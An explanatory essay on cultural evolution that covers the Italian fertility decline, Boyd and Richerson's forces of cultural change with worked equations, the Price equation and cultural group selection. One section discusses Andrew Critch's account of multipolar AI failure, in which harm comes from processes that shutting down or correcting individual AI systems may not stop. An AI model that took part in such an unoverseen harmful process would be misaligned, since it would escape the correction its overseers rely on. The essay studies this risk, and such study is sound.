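# Cultural evolution as a model of how practices are selected without anyone intending the result

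## How practices can change without anyone intending the result

Cultural evolution is the study of how beliefs, norms, skills and customs change as people learn them from one another. Its founders applied the mathematics that biologists use for genes to learned things such as languages, farming methods and marriage rules. In this view, a society can end up with a practice that none of its members planned, and the change can still have a direction.

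In the nineteenth century, Italian women went from having about five children each to having about two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* takes this example from the geneticists Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman. Couples who stopped at two children presumably did so for reasons that concerned their own household, so the national birth rate could fall without anyone wanting it to.

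The decline is puzzling if one considers only natural selection. Italian women could surely have raised more than two healthy children, so those who stopped at two left fewer descendants. Suppose that children copied family size only from their parents, and that half the families in a town had five children and half had two. Two in every seven children would grow up in small families, so the small-family custom would fall from 50 per cent to 29 per cent in one generation and to 14 per cent in the next. It could spread only if young women also learned from their peers and from other women of their mothers' age. Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman found a further condition that is hard to guess without a model. Women had to be willing to adopt the small family while it was still rare around them, because copying the most common family size nearby would not have been enough.

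### The three conditions for evolution

A cultural variant is one of several alternative beliefs, norms, skills or practices that people acquire from others. For example, having two children and having five are variants of one custom. Social learning means acquiring a variant by observing, imitating or being taught by other people. A host is a person or AI system that holds a variant and can pass it on.

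Counting AI systems as hosts stretches the original theory a little. The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the ecologist Peter Richerson, whose version is now the most influential, define culture as information that individuals acquire from other members of their own species (quoted in *Trust and Cooperation*). Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman's earlier definition has no such limit. According to Brinitzer's *Historicizing the liberal antiracism of Cultural Evolution* (2024), it includes traits that people learn "by any process of nongenetic transmission". The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists it as an open question whether AI amounts to a third form of evolution, alongside genetic and cultural evolution.

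Evolution by selection requires variation, transmission and differential success. Hosts must hold different variants. New hosts must acquire variants from existing ones, accurately enough that what is common today affects what is common tomorrow. And some variants must reach new hosts more often than others, because of what they are like or who holds them. In *Gene and Meme*, Susan Blackmore, a defender of the theory of memes, treats these as the steps of a simple algorithm and holds that evolution is inevitable wherever information is copied with variation and selection. Genes are one way of meeting the conditions. Darwin's explanation requires offspring to resemble their parents, and it works equally well if they resemble them because their parents taught them.

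Here, "success" means reaching new hosts, which may or may not be good for them. The two-child family spread even though it left the people who adopted it with fewer descendants, which is a failure by a biologist's measure.

### Three meanings of "independent of intentions"

The claim that a practice changed independently of anyone's intentions could mean three different things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

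A practice can change without anyone choosing at all. Richerson, Boyd and Efferson (2024), in *Agentic processes in cultural evolution*, describe blind forces, which are causes of cultural change that "just happen", as opposed to decision-making forces, which work through learners' choices or inventions. Memories fail, learners misunderstand what they see, and in a small population luck affects which variants get copied. Natural selection is also a blind force. For example, Polynesian explorers made long and dangerous voyages to settle uninhabited islands, and crews with better boats or better navigation would more often have survived to teach what they knew. Boats could have improved this way even if nobody compared designs and picked the better one. Richerson and colleagues offer this as a plausible reconstruction and do not claim to have measured it.

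A different claim is that people did choose, but for reasons unrelated to the overall result. The Italian families fit this description, and much ordinary technology probably does too. Richerson and Boyd (2020), in *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages*, point out that even dinner forks and paper clips went through a succession of worse versions before one came to dominate. Each maker could have been trying to improve the fork in front of him without having the modern fork in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case that Joseph Henrich and James Broesch found in Fiji, where villagers with a reputation for growing yams also got requests for advice about fishing. The people asking want to catch fish, but if enough of them ask, the yam growers' fishing methods will spread through the village whether or not they are any good.

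Finally, the claim may be that someone did intend the result, but that the practice lasts for another reason. Imagine a Polynesian boatbuilder who designed a safer hull and explained its merits to everyone, but was ignored by his neighbours. The hull became standard a few generations later because the crews who sailed in other boats had drowned. His intention explains where the design came from, but not why it spread. This is easy to miss because the outcome matches the designer's stated purpose. Similarly, the preamble to a law is decent evidence of why somebody proposed it, but poor evidence of why nobody has repealed it.

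Many cases combine deliberate choice with unintended selection. Richerson and colleagues observe that political elites often choose to go to war, but the outcome still has a strong element of natural selection, because some societies survive with their institutions while others are conquered and forcibly assimilated. They want people to replace blind selection with collective choice where they can, and they cite the League of Nations and the United Nations as attempts to do this for war, with some success and a great deal of failure. This remedy makes most sense where nobody has been choosing. If millions of people are already choosing for private reasons, more choice of the same kind won't help, and somebody has to change what those people see or what they stand to gain.

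### From Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman to dual inheritance

Darwin noticed that languages change somewhat as species do. A mathematical theory of cultural evolution came a century later, and on Brinitzer's account it grew out of an argument about race. In the late 1960s the educational psychologist Arthur Jensen claimed that genes explained the gap in IQ scores between Black and white Americans. Cavalli-Sforza and the geneticist Walter Bodmer replied in 1970 that the data could not settle the question, and that environment, including a cultural inheritance from the days of slavery, could account for the gap. This explanation needed an account of how people inherit culture. At a conference the same year, Cavalli-Sforza compared invention with mutation and proposed measuring an idea's fitness by the probability that a person who encounters it will accept it.

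Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman published their first two models in 1973. According to *Half a century of quantitative cultural evolution* (Fogarty, Kandler and colleagues, 2024), the models were new in allowing a child to acquire a trait from its parents or from other members of the group, and in showing that the balance between those routes affected how much variety the population kept. The 1981 book *Cultural Transmission and Evolution* extended this work to almost 400 pages of mathematics, with a chapter for each of several transmission mechanisms.

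Boyd and Richerson came to the subject differently. In the early 1970s Richerson was teaching a course on human ecology with a sociologist at the University of California, Davis, when he realized that he could not explain how cultural adaptations arise. He found little about it in the anthropological literature. Meanwhile, the psychologist Donald Campbell had proposed studying cultural change much as biologists study genetic change. In *A Simple Dual Inheritance Model*, a 1976 comment on one of Campbell's addresses, Boyd and Richerson welcomed the proposal as a middle way between complete genetic determinism and complete cultural determinism. In *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985), they developed it into a full theory. Their main addition was to model the psychology of learning: whom learners copy, which variants they prefer and how they alter what they have picked up. They deliberately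 kept the models simple, reasoning that a model too complicated for anyone to follow is no more help than the world itself. The New York Review of Books repeated this reason with approval.

"Dual inheritance" means that genes and culture are two systems of inheritance that affect each other. People get their genes from two parents, but they learn culture from teachers, friends, rivals and strangers as well as parents. Boyd and Richerson argue that natural selection gave humans a disposition to learn from people other than their parents because copying a successful neighbour is beneficial on average. The same disposition also leads people to adopt some practices that reduce the number of children they have, which is how the two-child family could have spread. Culture also affects genes, as when dairy farming made the genetic ability to digest milk in adulthood more common. The psychologist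 Cecilia Heyes thinks this picture still overstates the role of genes, since people may learn their habits of learning from others as well.

Memetics, probably the most familiar evolutionary account of culture, does not describe how much of culture spreads. The biologist Richard Dawkins proposed in 1976 that culture has a counterpart of the gene, which he called the meme. A meme could be a tune, a catchphrase or a way of making pots, and it makes copies of itself as it moves from mind to mind. But a guest who tastes a cake and tries to bake it at home will seldom arrive at the same recipe, and a child who comes to believe in God after growing up among believers cannot trace her belief to any one of theirs.

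Boyd and Richerson's theory holds up against these objections because it requires only that each generation as a whole resemble the last closely enough, not that individuals copy exactly. Henrich and Boyd showed in a 2002 model that a population's mix of variants can stay fairly stable even when individuals copy badly, provided that learners tend to follow the majority.

Memetics also tends to blur the line between changes people choose and changes they don't. One can describe the same change in scientific opinion as a struggle among selfish memes or as scientists choosing the theory that predicts better. The first description makes it sound as though nobody chose, even though all the scientists did.

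### Why writers on AI risk became interested

Some writers on AI risk had also encountered a related problem. One natural way to make AI safe is to ensure that each system has acceptable goals. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021) asked what would happen if the harm came from a process that no single system, company or person caused.

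Critch defines a robust agent-agnostic process as one that tends to play out regardless of which agents carry out which steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. The walk is robust because if something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because people at the front and back can swap places, and whoever is in front navigates. Critch adds that someone who wants to keep one member away from the restaurant may find it easier to talk the whole group out of going. By analogy, he thinks that correcting or shutting down individual AI systems might not stop a harmful process, and might even be harder than changing the structure in which the systems interact.

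Critch thinks a control loop, meaning feedback that corrects deviations, probably keeps such a process on course. His leading candidate is competitive pressure to produce, which he illustrates with a story about automated companies. He does not regard these processes as agents or think that all of them are bad. He still wants to fix individual systems, and he compares studying the processes and fixing the systems to chemistry and biology, which both describe the same body.

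The definition leaves open what the control loop consists of in any given case. Cultural evolution could fill this gap, because selection among variants is a worked-out mechanism with the properties Critch describes. The Italian birth rate, for example, would still have fallen if any one family had been swapped for another. Critch himself draws on economics and on the sociologists' notion of a "field", a social arena whose structure explains how its members behave. Showing that cultural selection explains the control loop better than market competition does would take further argument.

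The restaurant example also doesn't show that a process can produce a result nobody intends, because everyone in the group intends to get to the restaurant. The group would arrive just as reliably, whoever led, if the walkers had voted beforehand to go there. So a process can be agent-agnostic without being independent of intentions in any of the senses above. Anyone who fears an outcome that nobody wants has to show that the process leading to it is both agent-agnostic and independent of intentions.

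### Value drift and random drift

Value drift is gradual change in what a society values or rewards, without anyone choosing the overall result. The individual steps may be deliberate, as when a parent relaxes a rule or an employer promotes a different sort of person. The definition includes rewards as well as values because the two can differ. For example, people may keep praising modesty long after their schools and employers have stopped rewarding it. Value drift can be for better or worse.

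Random drift is change in the frequency of variants through sampling accidents, and it can make even a harmful variant common. Suppose that half a population holds a variant and that each of N new learners copies one person at random. The expected share in the next generation is still one half, but the actual share will typically miss that by about √(0.25/N). With 20 learners, that is about 11 percentage points, and with 20,000 it is about a third of one point. Richerson and colleagues note that a large population can behave like a small one when its members learn from a few very influential people. If all 20,000 learners copy the same 20 randomly chosen teachers, the typical deviation is again about 11 points.

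Using the word "drift" for both is unfortunate, because random drift has no preferred direction and value drift may well have one. Richerson and colleagues describe how the modern fall in fertility has brought population after population down to replacement level or below. If sampling accidents governed family size, fertility would have risen in some countries and fallen in others, and it would hardly have changed in large ones. Accident is therefore a poor explanation, and something has been pushing fertility down. The common direction does not show whether people were copying one another or responding separately to the same economic pressures.

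## Boyd and Richerson's account of the forces that change culture

When a whole population's customs move in one direction, as family size did, Boyd and Richerson look for the cause in a short list of forces. Each force is a different way for the mix of variants to change from one round of learning to the next. A round may be a generation, a school year or a planting season. McElreath and Henrich (2006) describe the usual procedure in *Modeling Cultural Evolution*. Let p be the share of people who hold a variant, and Δp the change in p over one round. The modeller works out Δp from assumptions about what individual learners do, then finds the values of p at which Δp is zero. The population settles at some of these values. Others are tipping points, from which a small push in either direction carries the population further away.

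### Random error and random drift

Learners misremember and misunderstand, and one might expect their mistakes to wear traditions away. In a model by Boyd and Richerson that McElreath and Henrich retell, mistakes are what keeps a tradition capable of changing. Imagine that each young potter watches two older ones and makes pots of a size halfway between theirs. Averaging halves the variance in pot size, V, every generation, until all pots are the same and no other force has anything to work on. Fleeming Jenkin raised this objection against Darwin in the 1860s. But if potters also misjudge the size of each pot they look at, with an error variance of ε, the variance in the next generation is

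V′ = ½(V + ε)

and it settles at V = ε. Variety never runs out, because new mistakes replace what averaging removes.

Random drift reduces cultural variety. If learners have no preference among the variants they see, all but one will eventually disappear by chance. The probability that a variant will be the one that survives equals its current share of the population. For example, if only one person in a group of 20 has a habit, it has a one in 20 chance of becoming universal.

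### Guided variation

A potter who has learned one recipe for clay may improve it by experiment and teach the improved version. This is guided variation, to which Boyd and Richerson gave a chapter of their 1985 book. In its simplest form, a fraction g of the people who lack a better variant work it out for themselves in each round, so that

Δp = g(1 − p).

The change is fastest when the better variant is rare, because nearly everyone has yet to discover it. With g = 0.05, a variant that starts at 1 per cent reaches half the population in 14 rounds. Richerson and colleagues point out that these changes, unlike genetic mutations, need not be random with respect to usefulness, so culture can tolerate a higher rate of them.

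Experiments take time and sometimes fail, so it is tempting to copy someone else instead. McElreath and Henrich work through a small model of this choice. Some people find the right behaviour for themselves, which brings a benefit b but costs them c. Others copy a random adult of the previous generation for nothing. With probability u the environment has changed since then, and everything the older generation knew is out of date. Copying pays well while most people experiment, and badly once most people copy. In the long run the two ways of learning do equally well, which happens when the share of people who experiment is

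L = (b/c − 1) / (1/u − 1).

For example, if the benefit is 10, the cost is 2 and the environment changes in one generation out of ten, 44 per cent of people experiment. Copiers have the right behaviour 80 per cent of the time, so they earn 8 on average, the same as experimenters earn after costs. If experiments cost 5 instead of 2, only 11 per cent of people experiment, and copiers have the right behaviour only half the time. In both cases no one could do better by switching methods, yet people are no better off on average than if copying were impossible.

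### Content bias

People who don't experiment can still be selective about what they copy. Content bias means copying a variant because of its own characteristics. Useful variants have an advantage, but so do memorable ones. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives gossip-like information about social relationships and emotionally striking material as examples of the latter. Mesoudi's *Model 3*, a page of an online tutorial on simulating cultural change, distinguishes copying a trait because of its characteristics from copying it because of who has it.

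Picture a learner who watches two people chosen at random. If they do the same thing, she does it too. If they differ, she picks the more attractive variant with probability (1 + B)/2, where B measures the strength of the bias. Over the whole population this gives

Δp = B p(1 − p).

With B = 0.05, she picks the better variant in 52.5 per cent of the cases where she sees both. The product p(1 − p) appears because she can compare the variants only if she meets both, which rarely happens when one is rare. Content bias therefore spreads a rare variant slowly at first. With B = 0.05, a variant takes a little over 90 rounds to climb from 1 per cent to 50. It took 14 rounds when people could discover it for themselves at the same rate.

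That assumes the variant survives its first few rounds of learning. If one person in a large population invents a practice with this advantage, chance will eliminate it about nine times in ten, because its survival at that stage depends on whether a few learners happen to see it. Ten people may have to invent the practice independently before it lasts.

### Conformist bias and the threshold for a better practice

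Conformist bias makes it even harder for a new variant to spread. Mesoudi's *Model 5* gives the example of a variant that 70 per cent of people hold. A learner who copies at random adopts it with a probability of 0.7, while a conformist adopts it with a higher probability, whatever the variant is like and whoever holds it.

People have sensible reasons to learn this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a newcomer who, by eating what the locals eat, avoids both poisonous plants and the hostility that comes from breaking local rules. It also notes that the philosopher Tim Lewens finds the theoretical and empirical case for conformist bias weaker than it first appears. The strength of this bias is therefore uncertain, although a good deal depends on it.

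To get an equation, let each learner watch three people. Copying one of them at random would mean siding with a two-to-one majority two times in three. A conformist sides with it slightly more often, with probability (2 + D)/3, where D is the strength of the bias. This works out as

Δp = D p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

The last factor is negative when p is below one half and positive when p is above it, so the more common variant spreads. With D = 0.2, a variant at 70 per cent rises to about 71.7 per cent in one round, and one at 30 per cent falls to about 28.3 per cent.

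Now let the rare variant also be the better one. When both biases are weak their effects simply add up:

Δp = p(1 − p)[B + D(2p − 1)].

Apart from the cases where everyone or no one has the variant, the change is zero only when the bracket is zero, which happens at

p = (1 − B/D)/2.

With B = 0.05 and D = 0.2, this tipping point lies at 37.5 per cent. A better practice will spread to everyone if 40 per cent of people hold it, but will die out if only 35 per cent do. If it starts at 1 per cent, it loses about a seventh of its followers every round. The population can lose the better practice even though everyone leans slightly towards it.

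If B is greater than D, the formula gives a threshold below zero, so the better practice spreads however rare it is. With B = 0.25 and D = 0.2, its share of the population grows at first by about 5 per cent of its current size each round, which is the difference between the two biases. Once more than half the population has adopted it, conformity helps it spread, and the last holdouts disappear much faster than the first converts arrived. This is why the two-child family could spread in Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman's account only if women were willing to adopt it while it was rare.

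A little experimentation can spread a practice that would otherwise need a much stronger content bias. In the example with the 37.5 per cent threshold, suppose guided variation leads 1 per cent of the people who lack the better practice to discover it for themselves in each round. The practice then climbs from zero to about 9 per cent and stays there, because conformity removes followers as fast as discovery adds them. At 1.5 per cent, conformity no longer stops the practice, and it spreads to everyone. Two populations that differ this slightly in how often people try things for themselves could end up with opposite customs.

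A planner could also try to push a good practice over the threshold by paying or persuading people to adopt it, but Richerson and colleagues describe a difficulty in choosing whom to target. If everyone is a conformist but some people like the new practice more than others do, persuading those who already like it wins the most converts directly. It also leaves out the people whom the example of others will hardly move. Persuading these reluctant people first wins few converts directly, but conformity can then bring along the rest, who need only a small push. A planner who wants the largest total effect has to balance direct converts against those gained through conformity, and Richerson and colleagues say that researchers understand this trade-off poorly.

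### Payoff-biased copying and prestige bias

Often a learner can't judge a practice by looking at it, but can see how well its followers are doing. In payoff-biased copying, people compare their own results with someone else's and tend to switch if the other person is doing better. If w₁ is the payoff to people with the variant, w₂ the payoff to everyone else and β a measure of how strongly people respond to the difference, then

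Δp = β p(1 − p)(w₁ − w₂).

This is a form of the replicator dynamics, in which a variant's share grows in proportion to how far its success exceeds the average. Biologists use nearly the same equation for genes, with numbers of offspring in place of payoffs. This equation is also the same as the one for content bias, with β(w₁ − w₂) in place of B. So a record of how fast something spread is not enough to tell whether people liked it, envied those who had it, or had more children because of it.

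The speed at which a practice spreads can still be informative. Hybrid corn became available in Iowa in 1928, and by 1941 nearly all farmers had adopted it. It yielded about 20 per cent more than the older varieties. Researchers at the time were surprised that farmers took so long to adopt such an obvious improvement, but McElreath and Henrich were struck by how quickly they did. They treated each year as a generation and found that the corn would have spread far more slowly if a 20 per cent better yield had worked like a 20 per cent advantage in offspring. By the equation above, with β = 1, corn that 1 per cent of farmers planted in the first year would have reached only about 10 per cent of farmers after 13 years. Matching the date at which the corn took over required an advantage of about 50 per cent.

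McElreath and Henrich conclude that social learning must have magnified the difference in yield. That is possible, but their calculation includes only imitation, and a farmer could also plant one field with the new seed and look at the result. The shape of the curve suggests that another factor was also involved. For up to half the period, the actual spread lagged behind even the 50 per cent prediction, and then it accelerated. Conformist bias would produce a curve like that, and so would farmers waiting to see a few harvests before risking a whole crop.

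Prestige bias takes the shortcut further, because the learner copies people whom others admire without checking whether the particular practice contributed to their success. According to the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, Boyd and Richerson defend this habit on the grounds that it is usually far easier to see who has succeeded than how they did it. Mesoudi's *Model 4* adds age as another cue, since people who have reached old age must have known something about how to survive.

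Learning from admired people can also spread useless practices that those people happen to have, as it could with the Fijian yam growers' fishing methods. Suppose 30 per cent of a village fishes in a certain way, but 60 per cent of its admired yam growers do, by coincidence. If each young villager has a one in five chance of learning to fish from a yam grower and otherwise learns from someone at random, the share in the next generation will be 36 per cent. The change in share is Δp = c(q − p), where p is the practice's current share in the population, q is its share among the admired, and c is the chance of learning from an admired person.

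### Runaway prestige

People also learn from others what to admire, and this can start a process that nobody directs. The *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science* gives the example of enormous mansions and compares them with peacocks' tails. Biologists explain that peahens prefer long tails and their offspring inherit both the tails and the preference. In the cultural version, people admire the owners of large houses and copy both their way of building and their idea of how large a proper house should be. Taste and house size therefore become correlated. When the owners of large houses attract more imitators, houses grow, and so does the size needed to impress anyone.

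Whether this stops depends on how much taste rises with display. Suppose the average house has 5 rooms, the average person most admires houses with 6, and one round of copying brings the average house up to 5.5. If people with one room more than average admire houses 0.6 rooms larger than the average person does, then average taste rises by 0.3, to 6.3. The gap between houses and taste has shrunk from 1 room to 0.8, and houses will eventually catch up. But if one extra room goes with 1.2 rooms of extra taste, average taste rises to 6.6. The gap has widened to 1.1 rooms, and each round of copying will increase house size by more than the last until people run out of money.

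In biology, as McElreath and Henrich note, models of this kind readily produce ornaments that lower the fitness of the whole population. Richerson and colleagues think the cultural version might help explain the growth of the QAnon conspiracy theory and other ideological extremism, though they do not test the idea. It would require followers to admire the most committed believers and learn from them how much commitment to admire, which is plausible for some movements and could at least be checked by observation.

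### Natural selection of cultural variants

The forces described after random drift all work through what learners think, see or prefer. Natural selection can change a culture even if learners have no preferences, provided that people with one variant survive, have children or become teachers more often than people with other variants. McElreath and Henrich mention religious groups that grow because their beliefs favour large families. A school of American archaeology once credited this kind of selection with most important cultural and technological change.

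In their 1976 comment, Boyd and Richerson list reasons why selection on culture and selection on genes favour different things, though the two would favour much the same things if children learned only from their parents. Parents pass on their genes once, at conception, but they and others teach over many years, so a person past the age of having children can still influence which practices are passed on. A mother and father contribute equally to a child's genes but perhaps very unequally to its habits. What a child learns early affects what it will accept later. People can also teach children who are not their own, which is how a tradition of celibate priests can last.

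A small model shows when a variant can spread even though it lowers the number of its carriers' children. Parents have a weight of a in what the next generation learns, and teachers have the remaining weight of 1 − a. Carriers of the variant have a fraction s fewer children than other people, but their chance of becoming a teacher is higher by a fraction t. If both effects are weak,

Δp ≈ p(1 − p)[(1 − a)t − a s],

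and the variant spreads if (1 − a)t is greater than a s. One candidate is ambition for a career that takes long preparation, which the blog post *Hail Richerson & Boyd* connects with small families.

If a = 0.7, s = 0.1 and t = 0.3, parents matter more than twice as much as teachers, and carriers have 10 per cent fewer children. The variant still spreads, because 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 is greater than 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. But the margin is only 0.02, so while the variant is rare it grows by 2 per cent of its current frequency each generation and takes 35 generations to double, which is most of a millennium. Selection through teaching posts can explain such a change over the history of a church, but hardly within one century unless the numbers are far more extreme.

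The weak-effects formula also hides something, because these effects are not all that weak. Without the approximation, the share in the next generation is

p′ = a p(1 − s)/(1 − sp) + (1 − a) p(1 + t)/(1 + tp).

With the same numbers, the variant rises to two thirds of the population and stops there. While carriers are rare, their chance of becoming teachers is 30 per cent above the average. When nearly everyone is a carrier, non-carriers have the cultural advantage, because their chance of becoming teachers is only 23 per cent below the average and they have 11 per cent more children.

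Celibacy is the limiting case, with s = 1. When celibates are rare, celibacy spreads only if (1 − a)(1 + t) is greater than 1. If parents have a weight of 0.7, celibates need more than 3.3 times the ordinary chance of becoming teachers, but if parents have a weight of 0.2, just over 1.25 times is enough. Practices that leave people with fewer children can therefore be expected to thrive in matters that parents hardly teach.

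Boyd and Richerson's own 1976 model treats the conflict as a game between genes and culture, in which each settles on the best reply to the other. The result is generally not the best possible outcome for either. Some learned traits may reduce the number of children people have, but in this model the average effect of all learned traits cannot, because natural selection on genes would then have reduced people's readiness to learn from others.

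### The Price equation

The geneticist George Price found a way to divide any evolutionary change into two parts, and the division is useful for culture because it makes one say where a change happened. Let z be some measurable trait, such as the length of a boat, and let w be the number of learners who take a given person as their model. A bar marks an average. Then

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz).

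Collins explains in *Doing cultural evolution right* that the first term on the right represents selection. It is the covariance between the trait and success, and it is large if people with longer boats attract more learners. The second term represents transmission, measured as the average difference between what learners end up with and what their models had, with more weight on models who have more learners.

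For example, three boatbuilders might make boats of 8, 10 and 12 metres and have one, one and two apprentices respectively. Every apprentice builds his boats 0.3 metres shorter than his master's, perhaps because good timber has become scarce. The masters' boats average 10 metres. If the apprentices had copied exactly, their boats would average (8 + 10 + 12 + 12)/4 = 10.5 metres, so selection adds 0.5 metres. Transmission subtracts 0.3, so the next generation's boats average 10.2 metres. Someone who measured only the averages would see an increase of 0.2 metres and miss the two larger changes in opposite directions.

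Guided variation and errors that lean in one direction belong in the transmission term. Natural selection, payoff-biased copying and prestige bias belong in the covariance term, as does content bias if one counts each learner as the pupil of whomever she ended up copying. Luck also contributes to the covariance, since the builder of the 12-metre boats may have two apprentices only because he lives next door to a large family. "Selection" in Price's sense therefore covers boats that apprentices chose to copy as well as boats that remained because their rivals sank. Anyone who infers from "selection explains this custom" that nobody chose it has switched to a narrower meaning of "selection".

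### Which forces involve a choice

Richerson and colleagues separate blind forces from decision-making ones, just as Darwin distinguished natural selection from selection by plant and animal breeders, who decide which of their stock will reproduce. The decision-making forces, which they call "agentic", include invention, guided variation and all the learning biases, even the tendency to go along with the majority. They also include choosing one's partners, as when a team leader picks cooperative people and expels troublesome ones, and the team's success then makes cooperative people more influential. The only blind forces are random processes and natural selection. Richerson and colleagues describe the agentic forces as "quite important" compared with the blind ones.

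Boyd and Richerson don't measure how much cultural change is chosen and how much is unchosen. Measuring this would be hard because, under the replicator dynamics, both kinds can follow the same curve. The difference in speed does favour their view. Hybrid corn took over Iowa in 13 years, while the teachers' variant in the example above needed 35 generations to double.

In 1976 Boyd and Richerson agreed with Campbell that natural selection, acting on both culture and genes, is the main influence on human behaviour. They argued that people have too little information and calculating ability for planning to replace it. The 2024 paper has a different emphasis, but some of the difference is only in wording. In 1976 they defined fitness as how effectively a trait propagates itself, so a practice that people choose to copy is fitter. The 2024 paper uses "natural selection" more narrowly and counts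 that choice as agentic.

If the claim that cultural selection works independently of intentions means that nobody was choosing, Boyd and Richerson's theory does not support it in general. One would have to show that error, accident or natural selection produced the custom in question, rather than learners' preferences.

If the claim is only that nobody chose the overall result, the theory supports it well. Learners in the conformity model all slightly favour the better practice and still lose it. House builders in the runaway model want a house that people will admire, but each year a house has to cost more to win the same admiration. Richerson and colleagues make a similar point about models of population growth, in which people deliberately invent things and adopt one another's inventions without considering the large-scale problems that follow. The collective choice they recommend as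 a remedy for blind selection is therefore also meant to counteract individual choices with narrow or short-term goals. They concede that researchers in cultural evolution have studied collective decisions less than individual ones.

Some cases are hard to classify as either agentic forces or natural selection. In the model of parents and teachers, t is the extra chance that carriers have of becoming teachers. This might be because head teachers prefer to hire carriers, which would make the force agentic. It might equally be because people with fewer children have more time to teach, which would make it natural selection. The equation is the same in both cases, but in the first, one could ask head teachers to hire differently.

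## Competition between groups as a limit on harmful practices

Payoff-biased copying removes a harmful custom only if people who drop it do better than those who keep it. Often they do worse, because their neighbours punish them. In a 1992 paper, Boyd and Richerson showed that punishment can sustain cooperation "or anything else", including harmful customs.

A simplified version of their argument runs as follows. Suppose that following a norm costs each member of a group c, and that each of the n − 1 other members fines anyone who breaks it by h. Breaking the norm saves c and loses (n − 1)h, so people follow it if

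(n − 1)h > c.

Suppose that in a group of 20, following a norm costs 5 and each of the other members fines anyone who breaks it 1. Someone who breaks the norm saves 5 and loses 19. This calculation doesn't depend on whether the norm benefits the group, so it is the same whether members must help defend the village or cut off a finger joint at every funeral.

Punishing also takes effort, and Henrich and Boyd (2001) point out that people who obey but never punish can exploit those who do. In the 1992 model, the solution is a "moralistic" strategy of punishing anyone who fails to punish, so that letting an offender off is as risky as offending. Henrich and Boyd's solution needs only a weak conformist bias. When nearly everyone obeys, there is hardly anyone to punish, so punishers are barely worse off than those who don't punish, and the bias can keep them punishing.

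The norm in this example holds as long as more than 5/19 of the other members, or about 26 per cent, punish anyone who breaks it. Below that share, a person does better by breaking it. Two groups with the same land and similar people could therefore settle on opposite norms because they started differently. Learning within each group would then preserve that group's norm, even if the other group's was better.

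### Three ways in which groups can sort norms

Cultural group selection occurs when variants spread because the groups that hold them survive, grow or are imitated more than other groups. In *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, the anthropologists Handley and Mathew (2020) illustrate this with two norms about stealing livestock. One population forbids stealing from anybody who follows the same norm. Another forbids stealing only from relatives, so its members keep losing animals to one another. One herder in the second population can't fix this by behaving better, because he would break the local norm and his neighbours would still rob him.

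The better norm could spread through the defeat and dispersal of groups that lack it. The population with less internal theft grows, fights as a larger unit and takes the best pasture, while the losing group breaks up. The losers need not die for the norm to spread. If they scatter among other groups, they arrive as a minority and conform because their hosts punish violations. The winners settle the vacated land and take their norm with them. This is natural selection, and it works even if nobody connects the victory with the rule about theft.

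Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003), in *The evolution of altruistic punishment*, modelled this route for groups whose members gain nothing personally by punishing. According to *Joint effects of voluntary participation and group selection*, one group starts with only punishers and the other 127 with only defectors, who contribute nothing to the common good. In each period people contribute or defect, punishers fine the defectors, and everyone may copy someone with a higher payoff, usually from the same group. Some groups then meet in pairs and one takes over the other, with the more cooperative group more likely to win. Cooperation and punishment can last in this model even when groups are large. Cooperating lowers a person's payoff by the same amount however many others cooperate, but punishing lowers it less as defectors become rare, so conflict between groups has to offset only a small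 disadvantage.

In Boyd and Richerson's 2002 model, norms spread between groups by imitation instead of conquest. Herders notice that the people across the valley have larger herds, and some adopt their norm against stealing. Early adopters gain little while everyone around them still steals, so others have to join them fast enough to carry the group past its tipping point. A slightly higher rate of copying from neighbours can decide whether the norm stalls or takes over the whole group, as with private discovery in the earlier conformity example. The next group can then copy the converted one. The norm can spread much faster this way than by conquest, because no group has to collapse first.

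Outsiders can imitate only the practices they can see. *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine* contrasts a radio antenna, which any passing boat's crew can notice and copy, with a good bookkeeping system, which might spread only because groups without one fail.

The remaining route is migration, the subject of Boyd and Richerson's 2009 paper *Voting with your feet*. Families leave the population with more theft and join the one with less, which grows at the other's expense as long as the newcomers adopt the local norm. If so many arrive that they keep their old habits, migration erases the difference that attracted them. Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach found in a 2006 experiment that people readily move from groups that cannot punish freeloaders to groups that can.

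*Cultural group selection and human cooperation* classifies conquest and faster population growth as natural selection, and copying and migration as decision-making. But these decisions may have little to do with a group's norms. A family that moves to a place where its herds are safer also comes under the local rule about theft, even if it never considered that rule. Migration can therefore improve a society's norms without anyone comparing them.

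### How much groups differ, and how long sorting takes

Competition between groups can sort practices only if the groups differ in them. The usual measure of this difference is F_ST, the fraction of the total variation in a trait that lies between groups. If 60 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of another of the same size hold a norm, F_ST is 0.04. It is 0 if the groups are alike and 1 if everyone in one group holds the norm and nobody in the other does.

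Applying the Price equation once to groups and once to the people inside them shows why this matters. Let G be the amount by which a group's average success rises if all its members follow the norm instead of none, and let c now be the amount by which a follower does worse than a non-follower in the same group. With accurate transmission, the norm gains ground if

G/c > (1 − F_ST)/F_ST.

For a norm to spread when F_ST is 0.005, the group's gain must be 199 times the individual's loss, but when F_ST is 0.05 it need only be 19 times. If punishment already leaves individuals better off obeying the norm than breaking it, F_ST affects only how fast the norm spreads.

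Bell, Richerson and McElreath (2009) compared answers to the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes and beliefs, with existing genetic data. Between neighbouring countries, cultural F_ST was about ten times as large as genetic F_ST. Later studies have found a similar gap. Handley and Mathew cite an analysis of 27 adjacent ethnic groups in the Congo in which the largest genetic F_ST was 0.002, which would require a gain 499 times the loss. Migrants bring their genes but may give up their customs, which is enough to explain the gap between the two measures.

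These figures make selection between groups far more plausible for culture than for genes, but they don't show that it has happened. People in neighbouring countries may answer a survey differently because one country is richer, and many of the attitudes surveyed may not affect which country prospers.

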